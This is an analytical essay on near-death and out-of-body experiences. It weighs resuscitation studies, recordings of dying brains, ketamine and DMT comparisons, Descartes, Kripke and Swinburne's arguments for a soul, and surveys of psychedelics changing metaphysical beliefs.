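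In the second AWARE study, Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023, *AWAreness during REsuscitation*) had staff at 25 hospitals carry equipment to the bedside during resuscitation. A tablet showed an image, headphones played a sound, and sensors recorded brain waves and the brain's oxygen level. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 completed interviews. Eleven reported memories or perceptions suggestive of consciousness, and six of these had what the researchers call a transcendent "recalled experience of death". Nobody identified the image. One person identified the sound, but because it came through headphones, this suggests that the patient's hearing was working and is not evidence of where the patient's mind was.

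Parnia's team has since tested patients undergoing the same procedure as Reynolds. For *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2025), Ross, Jan and colleagues recruited 36 patients whose surgeons planned to stop their circulation. A tablet displayed an image during the arrest while headphones repeated "apple, pear, banana". None of the 35 patients interviewed remembered the image or the words.

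Three of the 35 patients did name those fruits when asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, and the researchers suggest that these patients may have learned the words unconsciously. But apples, pears and bananas are among the first fruits anyone would name, so without a comparison group who heard nothing, we can't tell whether three out of 35 is more than chance.

| Study | Starting group | Interviewed | Remembered something | Result of the image test |
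|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* | 2,060 cardiac arrests | About 140 | 55 | Neither patient with visual memories had a target in the room |
| Sterz and colleagues | Survivors of cardiac arrest only | 126 | 20 in detail | One possible match, which was wrong |
| Parnia and colleagues | 567 cardiac arrests | 28 | 11 | Nobody identified the image |
| Ross and colleagues | 36 planned operations | 35 | 3 | Nobody recalled the image |

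None of these studies recorded a success, but they included very few real tests. The second AWARE study found only six people with transcendent experiences among 567 cardiac arrests, and not everyone who has such an experience sees the room from above. At that rate, finding a hundred such people would take more than 9,000 arrests. The results count against the idea that patients near death routinely see the room from above. They can't exclude a rare ability, though nobody has yet given a good reason to believe in one.

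### When did the experience happen?

An account given after recovery doesn't establish when the patient had the experience. Someone who remembers a tunnel of light may have seen it as their blood pressure fell, during chest compressions, or hours later as the brain recovered. They may even have put the memory together afterwards to make sense of a gap in memory. How an experience felt is a poor guide to when it happened, since a dream that seems to last all afternoon may take a few minutes.

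The case for experience without a working brain usually depends on the short time between the heart stopping and brain waves going flat. According to ScienceBlog, the psychiatrist Bruce Greyson of the University of Virginia says this takes 15 to 20 seconds. If the man in the first AWARE study was aware of the defibrillator's voice minutes later, he seems to have been conscious with no activity in his cortex. Parnia's team found this "perplexing".

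But a patient in cardiac arrest can still have some brain function once resuscitation has begun, because chest compressions push some blood to the brain. Nobody recorded this patient's brain waves, so the flat trace is inferred from what usually happens without resuscitation. In the second AWARE study, the team did record brain waves and found that near-normal rhythms sometimes appeared as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, although the brain's oxygen level was far below normal.

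Parnia and colleagues proposed that such rhythms could be a marker of lucid experience. In a press release, *New evidence indicates patients recall death experiences*, Parnia said that the experiences offer a glimpse of "a real, yet little understood dimension of human consciousness". Greyson (2024), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity*, replied that the data don't connect the rhythms to the experiences. Only two of the 28 people interviewed had usable recordings, and neither remembered anything. Greyson thinks that NDEs are hard to explain by brain activity, but for the same reason the study doesn't show that people had them while their brains were silent.

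Ross and colleagues had the same gap in their data. Only nine of their 36 patients had usable brain recordings. Six of the nine showed no activity while the circulation was stopped, and the other three showed delta waves, which are typical of deep sleep. None of the three patients who remembered anything had a recording. One of those memories, of a nurse trying three times to take blood, was from after the procedure.

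The Vienna study contains some indirect evidence about when the memories formed. Of the 20 patients with detailed memories, 11 (55 percent) had received resuscitation within about a minute, compared with 23 percent of the others. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the memories arose when oxygen-rich blood reached parts of the brain that were ready to start working again. Prompt treatment may also have protected the patients' ability to store memories. On either explanation, people whose brains fared better had more to report. Detailed memories were also slightly more common among people interviewed long after the arrest, in some cases more than a year, as we would expect if some memories gained detail as people retold them.

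In Nautilus' *The Afterlife Is in Our Heads*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes this further. He thinks most NDEs are false memories that the brain constructs later to fill a gap. This may be true of some, but the dating problem also applies to his view, because a report that doesn't show the experience happened during the arrest doesn't show it happened afterwards either.

Seth also raises a deeper difficulty for the view that the brain was inactive during the experience. The patient remembers the experience later, and remembering normally requires a trace that the brain stored at the time. A defender of the view has to say that the mind kept the memory by itself and passed it to the brain on returning. That is conceivable, but then it is strange that so many survivors remember nothing. In Vienna, about three-quarters reported a blackout.

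To show that an experience happened while the brain was not working, researchers would need a patient who accurately described something that occurred only in that period, and a continuous recording that showed no brain activity during it. Circulatory arrest during surgery is the best setting, because surgeons know in advance when the blood will stop. A sceptic could still argue, with some justification, that electrodes on the forehead had missed activity deep in the brain in a single case, but repeated successes would be much harder to explain away.

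### Activity in dying brains

Other researchers have recorded what the brain does as it dies. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* (Kayış, 2026) reviews this work. In rats deprived of oxygen, fast gamma rhythms of about 25 to 55 Hz increased within the first 30 seconds, and activity in different regions became more closely coordinated.

There is some evidence of the same thing in people. In 2023 a team at the University of Michigan published recordings from four comatose patients who died after doctors withdrew their ventilators. Two of them had a burst of gamma activity, strongest towards the back of the brain. The burst included the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, where stimulation caused the Geneva patient's OBE. Kayış proposes that the dying brain, cut off from the senses, makes a last dream out of emotional memories.

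The recordings are far from establishing this. Newswise's *Critique of recent report of electrical activity in the dying human brain* notes that both patients with a surge had epilepsy, so the surges may have been related to that. Discover Magazine's *Analyzing Brain Waves for Near-Death Experiences* reports that the other two patients had no surge. The surges came while the patients' oxygen was falling but before their hearts had stopped, so they don't show what the brain does during cardiac arrest. All four patients died without waking, so nobody knows whether any of them experienced anything.

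A separate recording from 2022 came from one patient who died during monitoring. Greyson and the cardiologist Pim van Lommel (2023) question whether the signals came from the brain and whether the reported time of cardiac arrest was right. They conclude that the case isn't adequate evidence that memory processing continues after death. Both are sympathetic to the idea that consciousness can outlast brain function, which gives them a motive to criticise these studies, but their criticisms on this point are sound. Kayış accepts a version of them, noting that gamma activity can also rise when inhibition fails or when cells become toxically overexcited.

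The surges still indicate that a dying brain does not always shut down quickly and evenly, although defenders of experience without a brain often assume that it does. A brain that is briefly active while dying could in principle support a brief experience.

### Ketamine, DMT and near-death reports

Drug users describe many of the same things as survivors of cardiac arrest. In 2019 a group at the University of Liège used software to compare about 15,000 written accounts of 165 drugs with 625 accounts of NDEs. Ketamine accounts were the most similar. Members of the group also assessed 13 volunteers who received DMT in a placebo-controlled experiment. On the drug, all 13 scored above the cut-off for an NDE on Greyson's questionnaire, the standard measure.

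In the 1990s, the psychiatrist Karl Jansen had noticed the resemblance between ketamine experiences and NDEs. He conjectured that the brain releases a substance like ketamine when its cells are in danger. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, and too much activity at those receptors can kill neurons that are short of oxygen, so such a substance would protect the brain and cause an NDE as a side effect. No empirical evidence supports this conjecture, as Fritz, Pichelin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Near‐Death Experience During Emergency Ketamine Use*. Jansen later described ketamine as one route to an NDE among others.

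People have made a similar proposal about DMT, which the body does produce. Rats release DMT in the visual cortex after cardiac arrest. But the human body makes only traces of it and breaks them down quickly, and Kayış acknowledges there is no evidence that it reaches a psychedelic level in the human brain.

Fritz and colleagues describe a patient whose experience could have been caused by low blood oxygen, ketamine or both. The 73-year-old woman had severe lung disease and was unresponsive when the ambulance arrived, with dangerously low blood oxygen. Because of a misunderstanding about how to dilute the drug, she received 500 mg of ketamine before doctors inserted a breathing tube. That was 7 mg per kg of adjusted body weight, while the usual dose is 1 to 2 mg per kg. She later described a white place, a crowd that seemed to be family, and a figure who put a hand on her and would not let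 her pass because it wasn't her time.

Two weeks after the emergency, she also said she had seen herself from above, lying in a coffin. She had not been in a coffin, so this was not the scene around her body. Two months later she no longer mentioned this OBE, even when the interviewers asked about it. Her total score on an NDE scale had barely changed, from 34 to 32 out of 80, but her scores on eight individual items had changed. Passing through a gateway, for example, went from absent to the highest rating. She had some cognitive impairment, which may have affected her answers. Still, her case shows how much the content of a report can change while its total score stays nearly the same. Researchers who interview people only years later would miss such changes.

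The doctors could not say what caused the experience. Ketamine, the lack of oxygen or the build-up of carbon dioxide may each have been enough to cause it, and she was also given sedatives. She regards the experience as evidence of an afterlife.

The argument from resemblance is that ketamine produces its effects by changing the brain, and near-death experiences (NDEs) are like ketamine experiences, so a change in the brain probably causes NDEs too. This inference is reasonable but limited. The software compared the wording of reports, and people who have read about tunnels of light may use that language to describe a drug trip. Ketamine was the closest match among 165 drugs, but a ranking always has a closest match, even when the experiences differ.

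Even a very close match wouldn't show that the initial cause was the same. Ketamine, fainting and cardiac arrest could disturb the same later process by different routes, as drugs that act on different receptors might. Fainting is a good candidate for another route because, when researchers made 42 volunteers faint briefly, 16 percent reported OBEs and 47 percent felt they had entered another world. Peinkhofer, Martial and colleagues (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of near-death experiences*, found that 127 of the 632 reports in the Liège database came from events such as fainting, with no obvious threat to life.

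Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova doubt that any of the proposed brain mechanisms produces experiences that match real near-death experiences. In a UVA School of Medicine article, they object that people whose temporoparietal junction is stimulated don't see their own bodies or believe that they have left them. The Geneva patient did see her own legs from above. But her OBE lasted two seconds and involved no tunnel, light or dead relatives, so they are right that stimulation has reproduced only a fragment of what people describe after cardiac arrest.

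The resemblance does weaken the popular argument that NDEs are too vivid or profound for a brain to have produced them. Volunteers on DMT have experiences that score as NDEs while their brains are working and their lives are in no danger. The resemblance doesn't help with the dating problem, because knowing that a working brain can produce such an experience doesn't tell us what a particular patient's brain was doing during theirs. A follower of Huxley could also accept the whole comparison and say that ketamine and cardiac arrest both loosen the "reducing valve" by which the brain limits consciousness.

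## From seeming to leave the body to being able to exist without it

Researchers use hidden pictures and brain recordings to check OBEs, but many people who have had one see no need for a check because the experience convinced them. The psychologist Susan Blackmore had hers at 19, when she was short of sleep and smoking a little cannabis with friends in Oxford. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Explaining out-of-body experiences* (2016), she recalls looking down from the ceiling and watching her mouth open and close as she told her friends where she was. She was immediately convinced that souls can leave the body and survive death.

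There are two ways to argue from an experience like hers to a conclusion like hers. The argument from seeming is that it seemed to her that she was outside her body, so she probably was. The argument from conceivability, which goes back to Descartes, is that she can clearly conceive of existing without a body, so she could exist without one, so she is not her body. The first argument is about what happened that night, while the second is about what could happen and would be no better or worse if nobody had ever had an OBE.

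### The argument from seeming

Spelled out, the argument is:

1. During the OBE, it seemed to me that I was outside my body.
2. If something seems to someone to be so, it probably is, unless there is good reason to doubt it.
3. There is no good reason to doubt it here.
4. So I was probably outside my body.

We rely on something like step 2 whenever we believe there is a cup on the table because we seem to see one, and without it we could hardly believe anything. The difficulty is deciding exactly what seemed to be true and whether there is reason to doubt it.

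In most OBEs, people seem to be somewhere else, which isn't the same as seeming to have no body. Metzinger quotes a second report by Waelti, the biochemist who rolled out of bed and felt no bump. In it, Waelti pulls his hands out of his paralysed physical hands as if they were "a stiff pair of gloves", then floats across the bed in a body with real limbs. Taken at face value, his experience would show that he had two bodies.

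Other people feel bodiless during an OBE. Metzinger generally denies that OBEs are states of disembodiment, but he also writes that some people having one experience themselves as "disembodied, thinking selves." But that experience doesn't show that they have no brain. People don't feel their brains in ordinary life either, so not feeling a brain is no sign that it is missing or idle.

There are also good reasons for doubt. When Blackmore tried to return to her body, she found it headless and the room distorted, so at least some of what seemed true during her OBE was false. People can also have much the same impression when they clearly haven't left their bodies. Metzinger mentions virtual reality systems in which users watch their own body move about in a simulated scene, which they often describe as an out-of-body experience even if they have never had a natural one.

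People sometimes answer that their OBE was too vivid to be an illusion. Windt offers a useful comparison from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who reported that after being given ether he dreamt about a hundred times, in a single dream, that he had woken up. Someone in a false awakening can feel sure they are awake and be wrong. The philosopher John Locke similarly argued that when people believed God had spoken to them, the strength of their conviction didn't show where it came from.

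An out-of-body experience gives very little support to the claim that the person was outside their body. A confirmed sighting of a picture hidden from the person's physical view would change that, but there has been none under good conditions.

### Descartes and Kripke

Descartes would not have accepted the argument from seeming. He began his *Meditations* by doubting his senses, partly because he had often dreamt that he was sitting dressed by the fire when he was lying undressed in bed. Later in the book he argued from what he could clearly understand. He could understand himself as a thing that thinks and takes up no space, and his body as a thing that takes up space and doesn't think. If he could clearly understand them apart, God could make them exist apart, so they were two things. Without God, the argument is:

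1. I can clearly conceive of existing without my body.
2. Whatever I can clearly conceive of is possible.
3. So I could exist without my body.
4. Nothing could exist without itself.
5. So I am not my body.

The conclusion follows, and hardly anyone disputes that nothing could exist without itself. Most critics attack the step from conceiving to possibility. Someone who knows no chemistry can apparently conceive of water that contains no hydrogen, but no such water is possible. They have conceived of some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. A critic can say that Descartes made the same kind of mistake about himself.

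The philosopher Saul Kripke tried to show that this reply fails for some mental states. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, he argued that if two names pick out the same thing, it could not have been two things. If water is H₂O, there could not be water without H₂O. Likewise, if pain is the firing of C-fibres, there could not be pain without C-fibres firing. Yet we seem able to conceive of pain without C-fibres firing. When we seem to imagine water without H₂O, we can say that we are really imagining something that only resembles water. We can't say the same about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

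Many physicalists regard this as the most serious form of the conceivability argument. Levine concluded from it only that there is an explanatory gap, not that pain and brain activity are two different things.

Kripke's reasoning doesn't help someone who argues from an OBE that they can exist without their body. Whatever feels like pain is pain, but someone who feels as if they are on the ceiling may not be there. Appearance and reality can differ for a person's location, as they can for the composition of water. Kripke's argument also concerns whether pain is identical to a brain process. A property dualist can agree that it isn't and still hold that pain without a brain is impossible under the laws of nature.

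### Swinburne's proof of a soul

The British philosopher Richard Swinburne defends an argument about the whole person. Swinburne (1996), in *Dualism Intact*, uses four statements:

- p: In 1984 I am alive and conscious.
- q: Something destroys my whole body just as 1984 ends.
- r: I have a soul during 1984.
- s: I am still in existence the following year.

He then gives three premises, where ◇ means "it is logically possible that" and x is any statement about 1984 that is compatible with p and q:

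1. p
2. For every x, ◇(p ∧ q ∧ x ∧ s)
3. ¬◇(p ∧ q ∧ ¬r ∧ s)

The argument's premises are that I am conscious in 1984, that I could survive the sudden destruction of my body whatever else was true that year, and that I could not survive it without a soul.

Suppose that having no soul were compatible with being conscious and then losing my body. "I have no soul" would then be one of the statements that x can stand for, so by premise 2 I could survive without a soul, which premise 3 rules out. So anyone who is conscious in 1984, and whose body is destroyed at the end of the year, has a soul in 1984. But what happens to my body at the end of the year can't affect whether I had a soul earlier that year, so every conscious person has a soul.

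Premise 3 rests on a general view about what a thing needs to keep existing. A desk at three o'clock is the same desk as the one at two only if some of its material is still there. An oak can remain the same tree while replacing all its atoms, but only if it replaces them gradually. If my whole body vanished in an instant and I still existed, some other part of me must have continued to exist.

The critics William Alston and Thomas Smythe let x be "I am purely material in 1984". Materialists think x is compatible with being conscious and then losing one's body, since they think x is true of everyone who dies. But if a purely material person can't survive the loss of their body, premise 2 is false.

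Swinburne replies that nobody could be both conscious and purely material, so x can't stand for that statement. He admits that this won't persuade anyone who is more certain that the conclusion is false than that the premises are true, and says the argument is for people without a fixed view of mind and body. But those people haven't decided whether they are purely material, and they have to rule that out to accept premise 2. Agnieszka Rostalska and Rafal Urbaniak, in *Swinburne's Modal Argument for the Existence of a Soul*, also find his reply unsatisfactory. They show that a weaker premise avoids the objection and still yields the conclusion, but they find the repaired argument circular in a subtler way, because our grounds for the premises already depend on the conclusion.

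Alston and Smythe, in *Swinburne's Argument for Dualism*, also argue that Swinburne makes a logical mistake. Nobody can be a bachelor and married at the same time, but a bachelor could have been married. Similarly, even if I can't be only a body and also exist without one, it doesn't follow that if I am only a body, I could never have existed without one.

Swinburne answers that what a thing is made of is essential to it, unlike a person's marital status. He borrows Kripke's example of a wooden lectern, which could not have been made of ice from the start. On this view, if I am only matter, I could not exist without matter.

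That seems right, but it creates a problem for him. To find out whether a lectern is wood or ice, we examine it. If what I could survive depends on what I consist of, I can't find out by imagination alone whether I could survive without a body. Sydney Shoemaker objected along these lines that thought experiments can't show what an actual thing could undergo. Swinburne agrees that they aren't enough by themselves, but replies that he also relies on the fact that he is conscious. He compares this to learning that Hesperus is a planet and concluding that it can't lose all its matter. But once we know that something is a planet, we know that it consists of matter. Knowing that something is conscious doesn't tell us what it consists of, which is why dualists and physicalists can agree that we are conscious and still disagree about what we consist of.

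In *The Revival of Substance Dualism*, a critic distinguishes two kinds of possibility that are easy to confuse. Perhaps someone could have a mental state just like mine but no body, and for all I know, I might be that person. But my ignorance doesn't show that I, the person I actually am, could exist without a body.

### Does an OBE make the argument stronger?

Swinburne thinks the way to show that something is possible is to describe in detail what it would be like and find no contradiction. He counts this as evidence, though not conclusive. Someone who has had an OBE might seem ideally placed to give such a description.

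People who have had an OBE can describe a viewpoint. Blackmore saw a room from the ceiling, with her own living body in it. She didn't experience the destruction of that body or the absence of a brain. Similarly, a film shot from the ceiling usually doesn't show the camera, but there was still a camera. She would have to add the claim that no brain was involved, and people who have never had an OBE can add it just as easily.

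Out-of-body experiences may even slightly weaken the case that a mind can exist without a body. People with working brains have them, so a detailed description of floating near the ceiling fits a person with a brain at least as well as it fits a soul. Someone who didn't know this might think that only a separated mind could have such an experience.

Even a sound version of Swinburne's argument would show only that we have a part that could logically exist without the body. The laws of nature might still make a working brain necessary for any experience. According to an essay from Internet Infidels, Swinburne rejects arguments from parapsychology, and arguments that souls survive naturally, as showing that a soul functions without a working brain, and he thinks any successful argument would have to go beyond nature. So the dependence thesis could be true of everyone in the natural world even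 if we all have souls.

### Where the idea of a soul may come from

Metzinger proposes that OBEs gave people the idea of a soul. He starts from words such as the Hebrew *ruach*, the Greek *pneuma*, the Latin *spiritus* and the Indian *prana*, which refer to a kind of breath that keeps the body alive and leaves it during unconsciousness and after death. This "breath of life" takes up space and consists of something finer than ordinary matter. It resembles the light second body that many people feel they have in an OBE.

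He then suggests that all human brains can produce OBEs under the right conditions, so people in any culture could have had them. Those who did reported them honestly, and they believed the experiences were real because nobody experiences their self-model as a model. Metzinger thinks this was "a highly rational belief" given what they knew. Over centuries philosophers made the idea more and more abstract, until the breath became Descartes's unextended mind.

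The resemblance is striking, but it's the main evidence for the theory. Metzinger doesn't trace any particular doctrine of the soul back to particular OBEs, and he says that researchers still need to find out how similar the experiences are across cultures. Dreams are a rival explanation. Windt points out that they are far more common than OBEs, and that almost everyone has sometimes seemed to leave their bed while asleep. The words for the soul suggest a simpler source, breathing, since anyone who watches a person die can see that it stops. Several of these sources may have contributed to the idea of a soul.

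Metzinger also concedes that even if scientists one day explain every OBE as an inaccurate self-model, and even if he is right about the history, it "still remains logically possible that souls do exist". He claims that science and philosophy would no longer need souls to explain anything.

### When an explanation weakens a belief

The concession is correct, because where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose I believe it is three o'clock because I looked at a clock, and then learn that the clock stopped last week. It may still be three o'clock, but I have lost my reason for thinking so, because the clock would have shown three whatever the time was.

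Explaining a belief weakens the evidence for it in the same way if the believer would have had the same experience whether or not the belief was true. Windt gives the example of the "old hag", a witch that people in many cultures have felt sitting on their chest when they woke unable to move. Sleep researchers can explain this by the paralysis and shallow breathing of dreaming sleep, which continue briefly after waking. Their explanation doesn't prove that there are no hags, but it leaves the reports with almost no weight as evidence for them. If brains can produce OBEs without any soul leaving the body, the same applies to OBEs as evidence for souls.

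Metzinger's theory doesn't refute the arguments of Descartes and Swinburne, since neither argues from OBEs. But he suspects that the self-model is why dualism feels natural to so many people. If he is right, this affects the conceivability argument too, since people might find it easy to imagine themselves without a body because of how their brains represent them, whatever they actually consist of.

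This kind of reasoning is easy to overdo. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James attacked "medical materialism", his term for dismissing a religious experience by diagnosing the person who had it. One example was the claim that Saint Paul's vision on the road to Damascus was only an epileptic discharge in the visual part of the brain. James replied that every state of mind has bodily causes, so if such causes discredited Paul's vision, they would equally discredit scientific theories and the opinions of atheists. He thought we should judge an experience by its immediate quality, its fit with what else we have reason to believe, and whether it helps people live well.

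James's reply defeats the argument that an OBE must be false because a drug or a seizure caused it, but not the argument from the stopped clock. Seeing a tree also has a cause in the brain, but the tree is part of the causal chain, and if someone cuts it down I stop seeing it. We can explain the Geneva patient's OBE by the current and the way her brain combined its signals, without mentioning anything that left her body.

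A believer can consistently add a soul's departure to the chain, but the explanation doesn't need that step. Blackmore notes that people who believe in an astral body can say the surgeons found the spot that releases it, much as some religious people welcomed reports of a "God spot" in the brain as the discovery of how God reaches us.

In *Naturalistic Entheogenics*, the philosopher Chris Letheby (2021) gives a modern version of James's point. He argues that psychedelics can't be ruled out as a source of knowledge just because they are drugs, since students take drugs to help them study. He also answers the objection that psychedelics disrupt the brain's ability to represent reality. They do make people misperceive things, he says, but that may be only one of their effects, and others might still help people learn something. He concludes that we have to assess each supposed insight separately.

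### How beliefs change afterwards

Metzinger writes that after an OBE it is "almost impossible not to become an ontological dualist". He cites a 1979 study by Karlis Osis in which 73 percent of respondents said their attitude to life after death had changed and 67 percent said they feared death less. In a 1984 study by Glen Gabbard and Stuart Twemlow, 66 percent said they had come to believe in life after death.

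These figures are high, but they don't quite support "almost impossible", since a third of the second group reported no such conversion (some may have believed already). They also rely on people's memories of what they used to believe. The change isn't always permanent, either. Blackmore became a parapsychologist to prove her lecturers wrong, and for several years kept a target on her kitchen wall for people to read during their OBEs. Nobody managed it, and she now thinks there was never anything that could leave the body.

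Studies of psychedelics have a similar weakness when researchers ask only afterwards. In a survey cited in *Navigating groundlessness*, half of the atheists who had taken DMT said they were no longer atheists. In *Learning from boundlessness*, 72 percent of about 90 psychedelic users reported a shift in their metaphysical beliefs. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, asked 1,606 people which things they had considered conscious before the experience and which they considered conscious afterwards. The share who considered insects conscious rose from 33 to 57 percent. But the survey included only people who said a psychedelic experience had changed their beliefs, so it can't show how often this happens.

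It is better to ask people before they take the drug. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) did this in an online survey of people about to attend a psychedelic ceremony. It also used some of the same questions with patients in a depression trial, who received either two 25 mg doses of psilocybin or six weeks of the antidepressant escitalopram. *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist Believer Status* (Nayak, White and colleagues, 2024) followed people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. *How Does Psychedelic Use Relate to Aspects of Religiosity/Spirituality?* (Cherniak and Granqvist) used two British birth cohorts and a survey that followed people in Britain and the United States over time. *Psychedelics linked to religious disaffiliation—but not spiritual change—in large-scale study* (Dolan,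 2025) summarises its results.

| Study | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timmermann and colleagues, ceremonies | 122, before and after | Shift away from physicalism, with an effect size of 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months |
| Timmermann and colleagues, depression trial | 30 on psilocybin, 29 on escitalopram | Shift of 0.45 after psilocybin, no significant change after escitalopram |
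| Nayak, White and colleagues | 657 people planning to take psilocybin | More willing to attribute minds to plants and rocks, little or no change in dualism or in belief in God |
| Cherniak and Granqvist | Two birth cohorts and a survey over time | Users more likely to have left their religion, but no link with changes in spirituality or religiosity over time |

The ceremony study had 866 respondents, but its before-and-after comparisons cover only 122 of them, and people whose views had changed may have been more willing to keep answering. The shift was larger among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic before. It was also related to how emotionally in tune people felt with the rest of the group, and the strength of that relationship depended on how prone they were to follow their peers. Some of the change may therefore have come from the group's influence. The depression trial had a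 proper comparison group, but the difference between the groups was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. Patients may also have picked up the views of the staff, which nobody measured.

The score Timmermann's team used also combines beliefs philosophers keep apart. Someone's score could rise because they had come to believe in a separate mental realm, or because they had come to accept panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic feature of everything. Panpsychists needn't think that a person can outlive their brain. Agreement with dualism increased on average, but 37 percent of initially firm dualists moved to a mixed position or to no clear preference.

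Nayak, White and colleagues studied more people than Timmermann's team, but had no comparison group that took nothing. Their results may differ because the two teams asked different questions and recruited people in different settings. The safest conclusion is that psychedelics make many people more inclined to see minds in other things. The evidence that the drugs turn people into dualists is mixed, and the average change is modest at most.

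The pattern may be different for belief in survival after death. *A scoping review of the effects of serotonergic psychedelics* describes a double-blind trial in which healthy volunteers took several doses of psilocybin in a very supportive setting and came away with a stronger sense that something continues after death. This is evidence about psilocybin's effect on people's expectations. As with the stopped clock, it would be evidence for survival itself only if the drug were more likely to have this effect in a world where people do survive death.

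### Letheby's naturalism and a critic

Some patients with terminal cancer are less afraid after taking psilocybin, and some of them come to feel that consciousness continues after death. The journalist Michael Pollan asked whether the treatment was "simply foisting a comforting delusion on the sick and dying". Letheby turns the worry into an argument:

1. Naturalism is true, meaning that the mind is physical and there are no gods or souls.
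2. If psychedelic therapy gives patients a poor grasp of reality, we should hesitate to recommend it.
3. If naturalism is true, psychedelic therapy does give patients a poor grasp of reality.
4. So we should hesitate to recommend it.

Letheby accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Patients who have a "mystical-type" experience tend to benefit most, but the questionnaires that define such an experience don't require a belief in anything supernatural. Pollan met the criteria on psilocybin and remained a naturalist. Letheby thinks the benefit comes mainly from loosening the brain's model of the self, which lets people see their lives differently and revise harmful ideas about themselves.

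He also thinks that people can learn something true from ego dissolution. They can learn from books that the brain constructs the ordinary sense of self and can change it, but someone who loses that sense on LSD learns this in the most direct way possible. On his account, people learn from ego dissolution how variable their own experience is, but they misinterpret it if they conclude that they met a cosmic mind.

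Letheby (2021), in *Introduction to Philosophy of Psychedelics*, predicts that changes in metaphysical belief should explain little of the difference in how well patients do. The evidence so far is limited. Among people at ceremonies, those who moved furthest from physicalism also gained more in well-being, but either change could have caused the other. Letheby has since argued that new beliefs may account for the reduced fear of death in particular. *Embracing change*, which compared long-term ayahuasca users with non-users, found evidence against this.

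In *Psychedelics and the Limits of Naturalism*, Sjöstedt-Hughes criticizes Letheby's claim that experiences are brain representations with some "consciousness-making property". He compares it to a doctor in a Molière play explaining that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Letheby admits that nobody has solved the hard problem. If we don't know how the brain could make consciousness, Sjöstedt-Hughes argues, we don't know that a brain is necessary for it, and we aren't entitled to call the experience of a cosmic mind a delusion.

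Sjöstedt-Hughes adds that Letheby's own theory of perception undermines naturalism. Letheby holds that everything we experience, including tables and other people, is a model inside the brain. Sjöstedt-Hughes asks why, if this is true, we should trust the physical world that appears in the model more than the other realities people seem to encounter on psychedelics.

Letheby has a partial answer to the charge that he assumes naturalism. He assumes it for the sake of argument, because it is the assumption that makes psychedelic therapy hardest to defend. If a cosmic mind does exist, patients who believe in one aren't deluded. His defence of the therapy therefore doesn't depend on naturalism being true. But Sjöstedt-Hughes is right that the book can't also prove that mystical experiences are mistaken, since it assumes the main premise of such a proof.

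The question about perception has a better answer, because we can check the physical world in ways that don't depend on a single experience. Other people see the same table, it is still there the next day, and anyone who measures it gets the same length. Blackmore's friends could have checked whether she still had a head. Nobody has found a comparable check for a cosmic mind, so one may exist, but we have less reason to believe in it than in the table.

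Sjöstedt-Hughes's remark about the hard problem also has a limit. There can be good evidence that the brain makes consciousness even if nobody knows how it does, just as people had good evidence that willow bark relieves pain long before anyone knew how.
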